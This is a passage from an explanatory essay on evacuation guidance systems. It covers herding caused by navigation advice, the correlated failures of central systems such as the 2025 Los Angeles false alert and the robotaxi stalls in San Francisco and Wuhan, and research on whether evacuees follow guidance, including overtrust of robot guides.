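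Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, studied what happens when the street already exists and an app shows it to more people. In the example above, suppose 80 percent of drivers know the back street. Their trip takes 36 minutes, and everyone else's takes 38. If the app shows the street to the remaining 20 percent, everyone's trip takes 40 minutes, so even the newly informed drivers are worse off. Any one of them would have saved time by being the only one to learn about the street.

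Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a network is immune to the paradox exactly when it can be cut into consecutive sections in which every route has at least one road that no other route uses. Two separate roads out of town pass this test, so the alternating queues at the fork are a different problem. Few real networks pass, and they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But failing the test means only that some combination of travel times would produce the paradox, so a planner would still have to check whether the travel times on a town's actual roads do.

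Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, found in simulations that the paradox can still occur when drivers use live traffic data, like that in navigation apps, or rely on their own past trips. In an evacuation, having police block the back street might help more than improving the app.

The first recommendation also affects what people do once they start ignoring it. In *Re-routing game*, Po and Yeung (2024) gave every vehicle in a small random network a route to a common destination. Some drivers then switched to the route that looked best for them, assuming that everyone else would keep their original routes.

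When the original advice was the shortest path, most vehicles began on the same few roads. The drivers who switched saw the same empty alternatives and tended to move together. Switching still helped overall because it spread the traffic out, but the benefit disappeared once about 71 to 76 percent of drivers switched. When the original advice was a coordinated plan that spread the vehicles out, no road looked attractive to most drivers, and their switches were almost uncorrelated. A coordinated plan may therefore lead to less herding when people depart from it. The study used only eight vehicles, because the number of cases in its exact method grows about ninefold with each added vehicle, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a city.

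### Ways to break up the herd

The most direct remedy is to assign each road a share of the cars. At the fork with two equal roads, the app would send alternate cars to A and B, and no queue would form. Choosing a road at random for each car works nearly as well. More than 30 of the 50 cars would go to the same road in only about 12 percent of minutes, and the resulting small queue would soon clear.

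Fixed shares fail when the assumed road capacities are wrong. If a crash cuts road B to 20 cars a minute, an even split adds five cars a minute to its queue, or 300 in an hour, while road A has spare capacity. The app has to detect the queue and change the shares without sending everyone to road A.

Another option is to withhold each travel-time update from some drivers, which Krall and colleagues found can prevent the growing swings. They also tried showing averages over a longer period, which helps when the data is old but hurts when it is nearly current, because averaging adds its own delay. An operator who doesn't know the age of the data could choose the wrong remedy.

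Bianchin and Pasqualetti's remedy is to control how fast drivers react by making the rate of switching depend on congestion. For example, drivers might be allowed to switch only when a road's travel cost is above its equilibrium level. The app would therefore need the equilibrium costs. Slowing everyone by the same factor would only lengthen the swings in their two-road model. Their proof also requires that a road lets out more cars as its travel cost rises, which is untrue of a road already at capacity, so the guarantee doesn't cover the congested roads that produced the lasting swings.

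A more troubling approach is to change the travel times that drivers see. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, worked out how sharply a displayed time $u$ may respond to traffic density $x$ if free-flowing traffic is to remain stable:

$$\left|\frac{du}{dx}\right| < \frac{2\mu}{\eta\lambda}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how quickly a road's outflow rises with density, $\eta$ measures how strongly drivers react, and $\lambda$ is the rate of arrivals. The displayed times are allowed to change less when drivers are more responsive or traffic is heavier. This restriction, together with a further limit on demand, keeps traffic that starts in free flow from becoming congested.

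Preventing overload can require showing people false travel times. In Garjani and colleagues' five-road example, true times overload the fastest road when drivers react strongly. One of the designed signals avoids this by always showing 6 time units for that road, when the drive takes about 3.8, even though the design includes a small penalty for inaccurate times. A false time might be defensible for spreading out commuters, but in a fire, someone who discovers that the app overstated the time for the fastest way out has good reason to distrust its next instruction.

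### How far to walk before changing route

In a building, herding can make people turn back and forth. Bi and Gelenbe (2013), in *Routing Diverse Evacuees with Cognitive Packets*, simulated a fire in a London university building. Their guidance software uses a method from computer networks, sending small probes to explore possible routes and report conditions along them. Evacuees who switch to the newest route at every doorway may start many good routes without finishing any.

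Their remedy is a minimum "movement depth", the number of doorways or other points on the map that a person must pass before accepting a new route. In ten simulated runs with 120 evacuees, the average number of survivors was highest at a depth of 3 and fell gradually at greater depths because people were following outdated advice. A related report, *Emergency and Normal Navigation in Confined Spaces* (Bi, 2013), shows a larger effect, but from only three runs. About 27 percent of evacuees died at a depth of 1, and none died at 3 or more.

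Someone could keep walking toward a fire because they haven't yet passed three doorways. To prevent this, the software regularly checks the route and discards it if the hazard has reached any part of it. Bi and Gelenbe warn that by then there may be no safe path left. The right number of doorways probably depends on how fast the fire spreads and how far apart the doorways are, so three may not suit another building.

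Wall signs need a different remedy because they have no record of who has already changed direction. Bi and Gelenbe gave each sign a set probability of switching when the recommended route changed. This keeps the signs from all switching at once, but for a while some of them point along a route the software no longer ranks best. If smoke has reached that route, those signs should change immediately.

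Bi's simulations also show that guidance can be worse than none if it ignores crowding. When the building held few people, roughly 10 percent of evacuees died if they followed their own maps and changed course only when they met the fire, and fewer died with guidance. With 120 evacuees, the shortest-path software sent nearly everyone along one route, and the people without guidance did best.

### A planner that expects to be obeyed

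The strongest reply is that herding is a fault of naive advice. A competent planner would predict the queue its own recommendation will cause and stop recommending a road before it fills. At the fork with two equal roads, it would send 25 cars a minute to each, avoiding the queue that would form if all 50 went to A. The 38-minute plan for the two-road town in an earlier section already works this way.

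This reply is right as far as it goes, and even a crude forecast helps. Bi and Gelenbe's software estimates the queue at a staircase or doorway at the time a person will get there:

$$q_{\text{arrival}} = q_{\text{now}} + (a-d)\,t$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the recent rates of arrival and departure and $t$ is the time needed to reach it. If 12 people are waiting now, 30 arrive each minute and 40 leave, someone a minute away should find a queue of two. With this forecast, the main exit's share of evacuees fell from 96 to 79 percent and more people used the other exit. In the most crowded simulations, the average evacuation time improved only slightly, because the exits themselves became the bottleneck. The forecast also extrapolates from recent arrivals, so it misses the people whom the software is about to send.

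A planner that counts those people needs information about how many are leaving and when, how much traffic each road can carry at that moment, how many drivers will obey, and what other apps are recommending. At the fork, if two apps each have half the drivers and plan only for their own users, each may calculate that road A can take all 25 of its cars a minute, and together they would send 50 a minute down that road.

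Overestimating or underestimating compliance can slow an evacuation. The plan for the two-road town needs 360 of 1,200 drivers to take the longer road B. If only 75 percent of them obey, the other 90 take road A and the clearance time rises from 38 to 41 minutes. The planner can correct for this by asking 480 drivers to take B, so that 360 do. But if all 480 obey, the evacuation takes 44 minutes, which is longer than either time without the correction.

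*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) proposes learning from data how drivers respond to different kinds of recommendation. That is better than assuming everyone will comply, but most of the available data will come from ordinary trips. Someone who ignores a detour on the way to work may accept one when fleeing a fire, or may refuse it because their family is waiting on the other road. Past advice also changes future behaviour. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) points out that drivers who keep ending up in jams on the recommended road might learn to ignore recommendations. A planner should use its forecast to set the initial share of drivers sent down each road, then watch the queues and adjust the shares in small steps.

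### Many assistants, few models

Personal AI agents, which plan and act for one user, could bring herding back even without a central guidance system, because many of them run on the same few language models. During a fire, thousands of people in one district might privately ask their agents for the best way out. Agents with the same model, map and fire reports could easily give the same answer.

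A navigation company can see where its users are and could divide them between roads. An assistant that answers one person may have no information about the other conversations, and nobody may be responsible for how many drivers are sent down each road. If assistants guided all the drivers at the fork and recommended road A to 90 percent of them, the queue on road A would grow by 15 cars a minute and reach 450 in half an hour. Live traffic data might only make the queue alternate between the roads.

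The routing studies contain no direct evidence that this happens, because their drivers follow travel times, signs or simple decision rules rather than a language model's advice. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy* comes closest, with simulated agents that learn routes by trial and error, but those agents represent drivers, not commercial assistants. Different assistants may also use different maps, and their users may ask different questions or ignore the answer. The concern is a reasonable inference from how herding works, but the size of the effect is unknown.

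Researchers could easily measure whether AI assistants send too many people down the same road. They could ask several assistants the same evacuation question from a few hundred addresses in one neighbourhood, then compare the share of answers that name each road with that road's share of the total capacity. If 90 percent of the answers named a road with half the total capacity, developers could have their assistants request routes from a shared planner that would divide people among the roads.

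## What happens when a central system fails all at once?

Herding causes a jam when too many people follow the same good advice. A central system can also fail everyone in the same minute, either by sending them bad advice or by leaving them without help. Its average error rate, even if very low, is a poor guide to how bad such a failure would be.

### Averages against extremes

Suppose 1,000 wardens each guide one group of people. Each warden sends their group the wrong way in 1% of emergencies, independently of the others, so about ten groups go the wrong way in a typical emergency. A central system that replaces the wardens makes an error in 0.1% of emergencies, but each error misdirects all 1,000 groups. On average, it misdirects one group per emergency, a tenth as many as the wardens did.

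| Over 1,000 emergencies | Wardens | Central system |
|---|---|---|
| Groups misdirected in total | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Emergencies in which no group goes wrong | almost none | about 999 |
| Groups misdirected in the worst emergency | about 21 | 1,000 |

Misdirecting 1,000 groups in one emergency does more harm than misdirecting ten in each of 100 emergencies, even though the average is the same, because firefighters can often find ten groups and turn them round. If firefighters can reach 20 groups in time in each emergency, the wardens' mistakes would leave about three groups without help over 1,000 emergencies. A single failure of the central system would leave 980.

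The example flatters the wardens by assuming that their mistakes are independent. If any two wardens' mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number $X$ of misdirected groups is

$$\text{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

where $n$ is the number of wardens and $p$ is each one's error rate. With $\rho = 0$, the number typically varies by about 3 groups around the average of ten. A correlation of just 0.01 raises that to more than 10. Wardens who trained with the same outdated floor plan could easily be that correlated.

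A designer can also make the central system more like the wardens by splitting it into fifty separate systems with 20 groups each. Firefighters could then reach the affected groups in nearly every failure, as long as the fifty systems don't share a map, a network or a supplier.

### The false alert in Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Eaton and Palisades fires began, the Kenneth Fire broke out and threatened West Hills, in the San Fernando Valley. County staff prepared an evacuation warning for the area and sent it at 3:56 p.m., according to a letter to Congress from Los Angeles County (2025). The warning went to nearly 10 million people, and LAist reported that it reached phones in Long Beach and on Catalina Island, off the coast.

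The staff had selected the right area. Their software, made by Genasys, passes each message to a federal system, IPAWS, which relays it to the phone networks. Each message should include an outline of the target area, called a polygon. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that the polygon never reached the wireless channel and that the software didn't warn anyone it was missing. The message therefore went to the whole county.

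Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. Cancelling should have kept the message from reaching more phones, but millions of people had already read it. Over the following days, phones kept receiving old alerts that the county could not stop. 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes an email in which the county said that it had no active alerts and that, in trying to control the error, "all efforts have been unsuccessful." In its letter, the county suggests that phone equipment was resending stored messages as its power came back. Garcia's office instead blames overloaded networks, missing message identifiers and long alert durations. On either account, the county could not make the phone companies' equipment stop sending the alerts.

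Garcia's office calls the original mistake a software failure. Genasys replies that "this wasn't a software failure" and blames a local network disruption that interfered with the transfer to IPAWS. The company adds that the operator had set up the alert correctly and that it went to the right area on every other channel.

These accounts partly agree, because Garcia's office also mentions the network disruption. But "software failure" seems the fairer description. Networks often fail in disasters, so software that sends evacuation warnings should be designed to handle this, and a check for a missing polygon would have caught the mistake whatever its cause. The network explanation is also uncertain, because Genasys traced the error to a newer version of its user interface but couldn't reproduce it. Garcia's office suggested in its report that the county's consultants look into the company's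 explanation, but they left the false alert out of their review, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One official said that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires.

Genasys has a better defence in the speed of its software. It says that in earlier wildfires an average of 40 to 60 minutes passed between a request to evacuate and the alert, and that its platform cut this to 6 minutes. A county that sends dozens of alerts in a week might reasonably accept a small risk of a false one if the others go out half an hour sooner. The 6-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 30 minutes that the Associated Press reported for the Palisades Fire, though the two may be measured from different starting points. The company also estimates that the time saved "likely saved hundreds of lives", but it gives no supporting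 data.

The repair was simple and took Genasys 48 hours. The software now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county, though this helps only if the operator, who may be tired, reads the warning. Genasys says the software also checks that the target area matches across channels. The county had the state send its alerts from 10 January and returned to Genasys on 30 January. The county also added the date and time to its message templates, which helps people recognise an old alert.

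After a similar failure, a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, Congress ordered the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to set minimum standards for the governments that use IPAWS, according to a letter to Genasys from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025). Five years after Congress mandated improvements to IPAWS, FEMA still hadn't fully set up certification for outside software suppliers.

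### The San Francisco blackout

The Los Angeles alert was a single wrong message, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis got into trouble in San Francisco because hundreds of them needed the same kind of help at once. The cars drive themselves, but in confusing situations they contact remote assistance staff, who answer their questions. The staff advise the car but don't take control of it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

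On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes the car first asks staff to confirm that it can go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked in smaller outages. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave the sequence:

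- From noon, traffic lights went dark, but for several hours the cars had little trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

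Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The agency's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis mistakenly counts stops as cars.

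Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, and Waymo says some were not, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. That rate might be tolerable for a single car, but the problem was worse for the city because the stops came close together in time and place. Mission Local (2025) reported groups of two to five Waymos stalled at corners across the city.

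The Transportation Authority found that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's filing mentioned only two cars that first responders had moved by hand. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company had at first refused to give regulators the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. Human drivers also jammed the streets that evening, and nobody has measured how much of the gridlock Waymo caused.

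The surge in requests also tied up Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. One of the supervisors pointed out that California law sets a limit of 30 seconds. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, but few cities can rely on having such direct contact.

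Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car followed a cautious rule that had worked well before, and an engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong.

### How the backlog builds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars are driving through a blackout. Each drives for 10 minutes, then stops and asks staff for confirmation, so at first the cars send 80 requests a minute. Because staff can answer only 40 a minute, a queue forms.

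Cars that stand in the queue send no new requests, and this eventually stops its growth. If $N$ is the number of cars, $T$ the driving time between requests and $\mu$ the number of answers per minute, the number $W$ of waiting cars changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \frac{N-W}{T} - \mu$$

It settles when the cars still driving send exactly as many requests as staff can answer, which gives

$$W = N - \mu T, \qquad \text{wait} = \frac{W}{\mu} = \frac{N}{\mu} - T$$

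Here, 400 cars stand still and each one waits 10 minutes for an answer. The queue reaches 200 cars after seven minutes, so by the time a manager has taken half an hour to understand what is happening, it is almost at its full length.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute at the start | Cars standing still | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 20 | none | none |
| 20 minutes | 40 | none | none |
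| 15 minutes | 53 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The table suggests why the afternoon in San Francisco could go well and the evening badly. Requests can double from 20 to 40 a minute without a lasting queue, but a further increase of a third leaves a quarter of the fleet stopped in the road. Waymo told the hearing that its cars met more dark signals as the outage went on, so they sent more requests.

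Small fixes don't help much beyond that point. With a quarter more staff, 300 cars would still be waiting. To remove the queue, the company would have to double its staff, take half the cars off the road or halve the number of requests. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce requests. An internal alarm now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This is probably the cheapest fix, but it removes a human check during a blackout, when drivers and pedestrians are behaving unusually.

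Waymo hasn't published its actual rates of requests and answers. It has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but declined to tell the city how many are available for how many cars. The calculation also leaves out cars that get an answer and still can't move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that staff might need to free particular cars first. A system that handles every request separately can't identify those cars. Smith also suggested that the cars may have lost their wireless connection, which would have cut them off from remote help.

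### Wuhan

Three months later, a lost connection may have stopped robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, in Wuhan, central China. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said 100 or more cars were involved. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city, so most of the fleet may have escaped the fault or been parked at the time.

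*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road, turning a trip of about 20 minutes into one of nearly two hours. The app still showed the ride as under way, customer service didn't pick up, and after half an hour he heard a recorded message citing a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the passing traffic. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that another passenger needed more than 20 calls to get through. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

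The official cause is still the police's first assessment, a "system failure", which explains very little. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the outage, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a safety rule to stop where they were. The article gives no source for this. The explanation fits what passengers heard and would account for so many cars stopping at once, but it remains an inference. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish its findings. In early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

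If the reported cause is right, stopping may have been a sensible rule for one car with a broken radio, though stopping in a live traffic lane can be unsafe even then. When 100 cars followed the rule within the same few minutes, they closed parts of the city's main roads.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. Three national agencies then called for safety reviews, and China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately confirm it. The review ended in late June, and some cities then gradually began granting permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

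A more lasting response is a mandatory national standard, which its drafters completed on 16 June. It requires a car's own software to handle the situation sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Passengers in three outlying districts of Wuhan reported rides again in August. But in November, local officials were still describing road tests in one district as preparation for a phased return of the commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

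### The Fourth of July

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. Crowds had gathered in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, to watch fireworks launched from the bridge. The bridge was closed, and when everyone tried to leave, dozens of Waymos got caught in the traffic. The stranded cars injured nobody, but ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some were stuck for so long that they ran out of power and had to be towed. One witness counted about 20 Waymos, and another described a long row of them with no ordinary cars in between.

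The cause is less clear than in December. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", which also held up human drivers. Many people in the area also lost mobile service. Koopman explained that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even if the cars were connected, a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 of them at once. Both explanations are plausible, but no one, including Waymo, has published how many connections were lost or how many requests went unanswered that night.

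The December repair would have done little in the Presidio. It reduces questions about dark traffic lights, but the problem there was a crowd and perhaps an overloaded phone network. After a failure, a company naturally fixes the trigger it has just seen, but the cars still share a small team of assistants and a mobile network, which many other events could strain. The fireworks were scheduled, so Waymo could have kept most of its cars out of the park that evening, which is easier than rescuing them. The company said it was committed to learning from the event but announced no specific change.

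Six weeks later, California approved a large expansion of Waymo's service. In May, regulators had asked for Waymo's procedures during major disruptions, and the company described its response teams and how it communicates with riders. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December blackout. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that road safety is a matter for the state's motor vehicle department. In *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, Gioino (2026) had already contrasted China's freeze with the lack of any federal law on driverless cars in the United States. China's regulators acted faster, but Waymo had to answer questions in public, so Californians know far more about what went wrong.

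### Attacks and false data

Nobody has attributed any of these four failures to an attack, but the 0.1% error rate for the thousand groups covers only accidents. An attacker would have to deceive 1,000 wardens one by one to misdirect every group, but could do the same by breaking into one central system, and could choose the worst moment to do it. If attacks succeeded in 0.9% of emergencies, attacks and accidents together would cause the central system to misdirect ten groups on average, as many as the wardens would.

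Attackers might not need to break in. A false road closure or a fake report of fire could redirect thousands of people even if the routing software worked perfectly. Some fixes also create new targets for attackers. A channel for alerting every Waymo to a blackout could carry a false message just as quickly, and a prompt asking the sender to confirm a county-wide alert won't stop someone who wants to send one. Requiring a second, independent source before redirecting everyone would help, but it would add some minutes of delay.

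Apollo Go's user terms, updated in August 2026, list hacking and network, communication and power failures as known risks, which riders accept when they order a car. But residents of an evacuation zone can't choose another provider.

### Where the comparison with people stops

Losing guidance should do less harm to a crowd than losing remote assistance does to a fleet of robotaxis, at least where people know the area. A stranded robotaxi is a two-tonne obstacle, but a person whose phone stops giving directions can still read a sign, follow the neighbours or ask a police officer. Visitors in an unfamiliar stadium would be worse off.

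The cars also failed in a fairly harmless way, mostly by stopping. None of the three robotaxi cases involved a central instruction that sent a whole fleet toward danger. When a system guides people, a wrong instruction may be the greater risk, and the false Los Angeles alert is better evidence about that risk. But unlike robotaxis, which carry out their software's decisions, people could judge the alert for themselves. A resident of Long Beach could look out of the window, see no smoke and stay at home, though people can also ignore a correct warning.

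Many proposed guidance systems refer hard cases to people. This works well on a quiet day, but callers can face a long wait when many cases are referred at once. Suppose a fire closes the last road for 3,000 households, the BEACON app refers them all to 911, and each calls once. If dispatchers could answer 40 calls a minute, the last household would wait 75 minutes.

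## Will people follow the guidance, even when it is wrong?

A guidance system depends on people following correct instructions promptly and protecting themselves by questioning wrong ones. Experiments and real fires suggest that people are often slow to follow correct instructions, or ignore them, and often follow wrong ones without question.

### Slow to leave, and rarely in panic

According to *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021), many people who hear an alarm assume it is false and stay where they are. Six hours after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, some people were still at their desks. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) points out that most emergencies begin with confusion and a search for information. Someone might ask a colleague or open a door to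 look for smoke.

When people do leave, they prefer to go out the way they came in. The Swedish researchers Benthorn and Frantzich had volunteers evacuate an IKEA store, and most walked past nearby emergency exits with closed doors to leave through the front. They were more willing to use an emergency exit if its door stood open and they could see outside. Families also try to leave together. The psychologist Jonathan Sime found that during the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, parents looked for their children before heading for an exit.

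Mass panic is much rarer than films suggest. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, analysed accounts by more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the 2005 bombings on London's transport network. People described helping strangers far more often than selfish behaviour. Drury and colleagues attribute this to a shared identity, in which passengers who had ignored one another began to see themselves as a group facing the same danger. Survivors may remember their own behaviour too favourably, and the accounts exclude those of people who died. But many disasters have produced similar findings, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain them all.

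Officials who expect panic have a reason to delay bad news or make it vague, which is harmful if the real problem is hesitation. *To Prevent "Panic" in an Underground Emergency: Why Not Tell People the Truth?* (Proulx and Sime, 1991) reports evacuation tests at an underground station in Newcastle. With only an alarm bell, the station took almost 15 minutes to clear. When announcements explained what had happened and where to go, it took less than six.

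Giving the reason for an instruction also lets people check it, which matters because instructions can be wrong. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, announcements in the World Trade Center told evacuees to go back to their desks. "Leave by the north stairs because there is smoke in the south stairs" is a better message than "leave by the north stairs", because someone who sees smoke in the north stairs will know the system has made a mistake.

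### Who left in the Palisades and Eaton fires

For the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, phone data gives a rough measure of how many people left. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, used counts of Facebook users who had location services switched on. Meta, Facebook's owner, groups the counts into squares about 2.4 kilometres wide and periods of eight hours. For each square, the compliance rate is

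$$E = \frac{n_{\text{normal}} - n_{\text{fire}}}{n_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $n_{\text{normal}}$ is the average count over 45 days before the fires and $n_{\text{fire}}$ is the count during them. If the count rose, the rate is zero. Jiang and colleagues measured it between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 8 January, the day after both fires started.

Evacuation rates ranged from 0 to 95 percent and were generally higher near the flames. In the evacuation zones, the average peaked at about 60 percent for the Palisades Fire and 40 percent for the Eaton Fire. Areas under a warning, which is weaker than an order, had lower rates.

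If an evacuation zone covers only half the users in a square and everyone in the zone leaves, the rate is 50 percent, so these figures don't mean that half the residents disobeyed. Meta also adds random noise to the counts and blends each square with its neighbours to protect privacy. The figures could overstate departures too, because a phone that has lost power or signal may be counted as a person who has left.

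The sample omits anyone who doesn't use Facebook or share their location. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the data representative enough, but these fires killed mainly people who were over 50 or had potential disabilities. A phone-based count probably misses a larger share of the oldest residents than of other residents.

Comparisons between areas are more useful than the percentages. East Altadena received its evacuation order at about 8 p.m. on 7 January, and west Altadena at 3:25 a.m. the next day. Departures from the west rose only after that order and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. This suggests that the order mattered, although some people had left earlier, perhaps because they could see the fire. The comparison covers only six squares, and eight-hour periods are too long to show whether people left at once or waited for daylight.

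Jiang and colleagues also measured the delay between order and departure, but their order times are unreliable. In their text, the first Palisades order comes ten hours after the fire started, but in their appendix it comes only an hour and a half after.

In 11 squares, the rate of damage to buildings was higher than the share of users who had left. Nine of these squares were around the Eaton Fire, and on average they were more socially disadvantaged than the others. Calling this low compliance can be misleading, because residents who never received an order, those who had no car and those who chose to stay all look the same in the data. The first group needs working alerts, the second needs transport, and only the third needs persuading.

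### Exit signs that people don't notice

Inside a building, guidance can fail because people don't see it. Edwin Galea's fire safety group at the University of Greenwich asked people to find their own way out of an unfamiliar building, as if in an emergency. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effectiveness of Emergency Signage and Its Implementation in Evacuation Simulation* (Xie, Filippidis and colleagues, 2012), only 38 percent noticed a standard exit sign directly ahead of them with nothing in the way, but nearly all of those who noticed it followed it.

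Galea, Xie and Lawrence then tested a sign with an arrow of flashing lights (*Experimental and Survey Studies on the Effectiveness of Dynamic Signage Systems*, 2014). About 77 percent of people noticed it, twice as many as before. The arrow on a sign like this can also change direction when smoke blocks a route, so a guidance system could control it.

A more noticeable sign can make an evacuation worse. Suppose 200 people are in a hall with two doors that each let through 73 people a minute. Those who notice a sign to the other door follow it, and the rest use the main door out of habit.

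| Sign to the other door | People at the main door | People at the other door | Time to clear the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 2.7 minutes |
| Standard | 124 | 76 | 1.7 minutes |
| Flashing, shown to everyone | 46 | 154 | 2.1 minutes |
| Flashing, shown to 65 percent | 100 | 100 | 1.4 minutes |

The flashing sign diverts too many people unless the software switches it off for some of them. In the example, everyone decides alone, as the participants in Greenwich did. But people in a crowd also follow one another, so a few who notice the sign could lead many others the same way.

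### A robot in the smoke

If people who notice guidance nearly always follow it, a wrong instruction could be very dangerous. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, in some trials, made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before going to the right one.

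While the volunteer completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building and away from the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. In some further trials, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet volunteers still followed it afterwards. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people didn't leave the way they had come in.

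A result of 13 out of 13 is not conclusive. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow a robot they had seen get lost, there is about a 5 percent chance that all 13 would follow it. Following the robot in the main experiment may have been sensible, because the familiar way out led through the smoke. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, since going back was clearly the safer choice. But the volunteers knew they were in a study, and some may have assumed that the university wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger.

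A later experiment supports the finding that people will follow a robot. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during sessions with 112 people. The robot offered to take them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 percent followed its guidance, according to the study's summary. The study compared individuals with groups and two styles of guidance, so it is weaker evidence about whether people will follow a robot they have reason to distrust.

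People have doubted robot guides much more in virtual experiments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants chose whether to use a robot guide in a maze, then chose again for a second maze. After the robot guided them badly, self-reported trust was 53 percent lower, and people who distrusted the robot usually chose not to use it.

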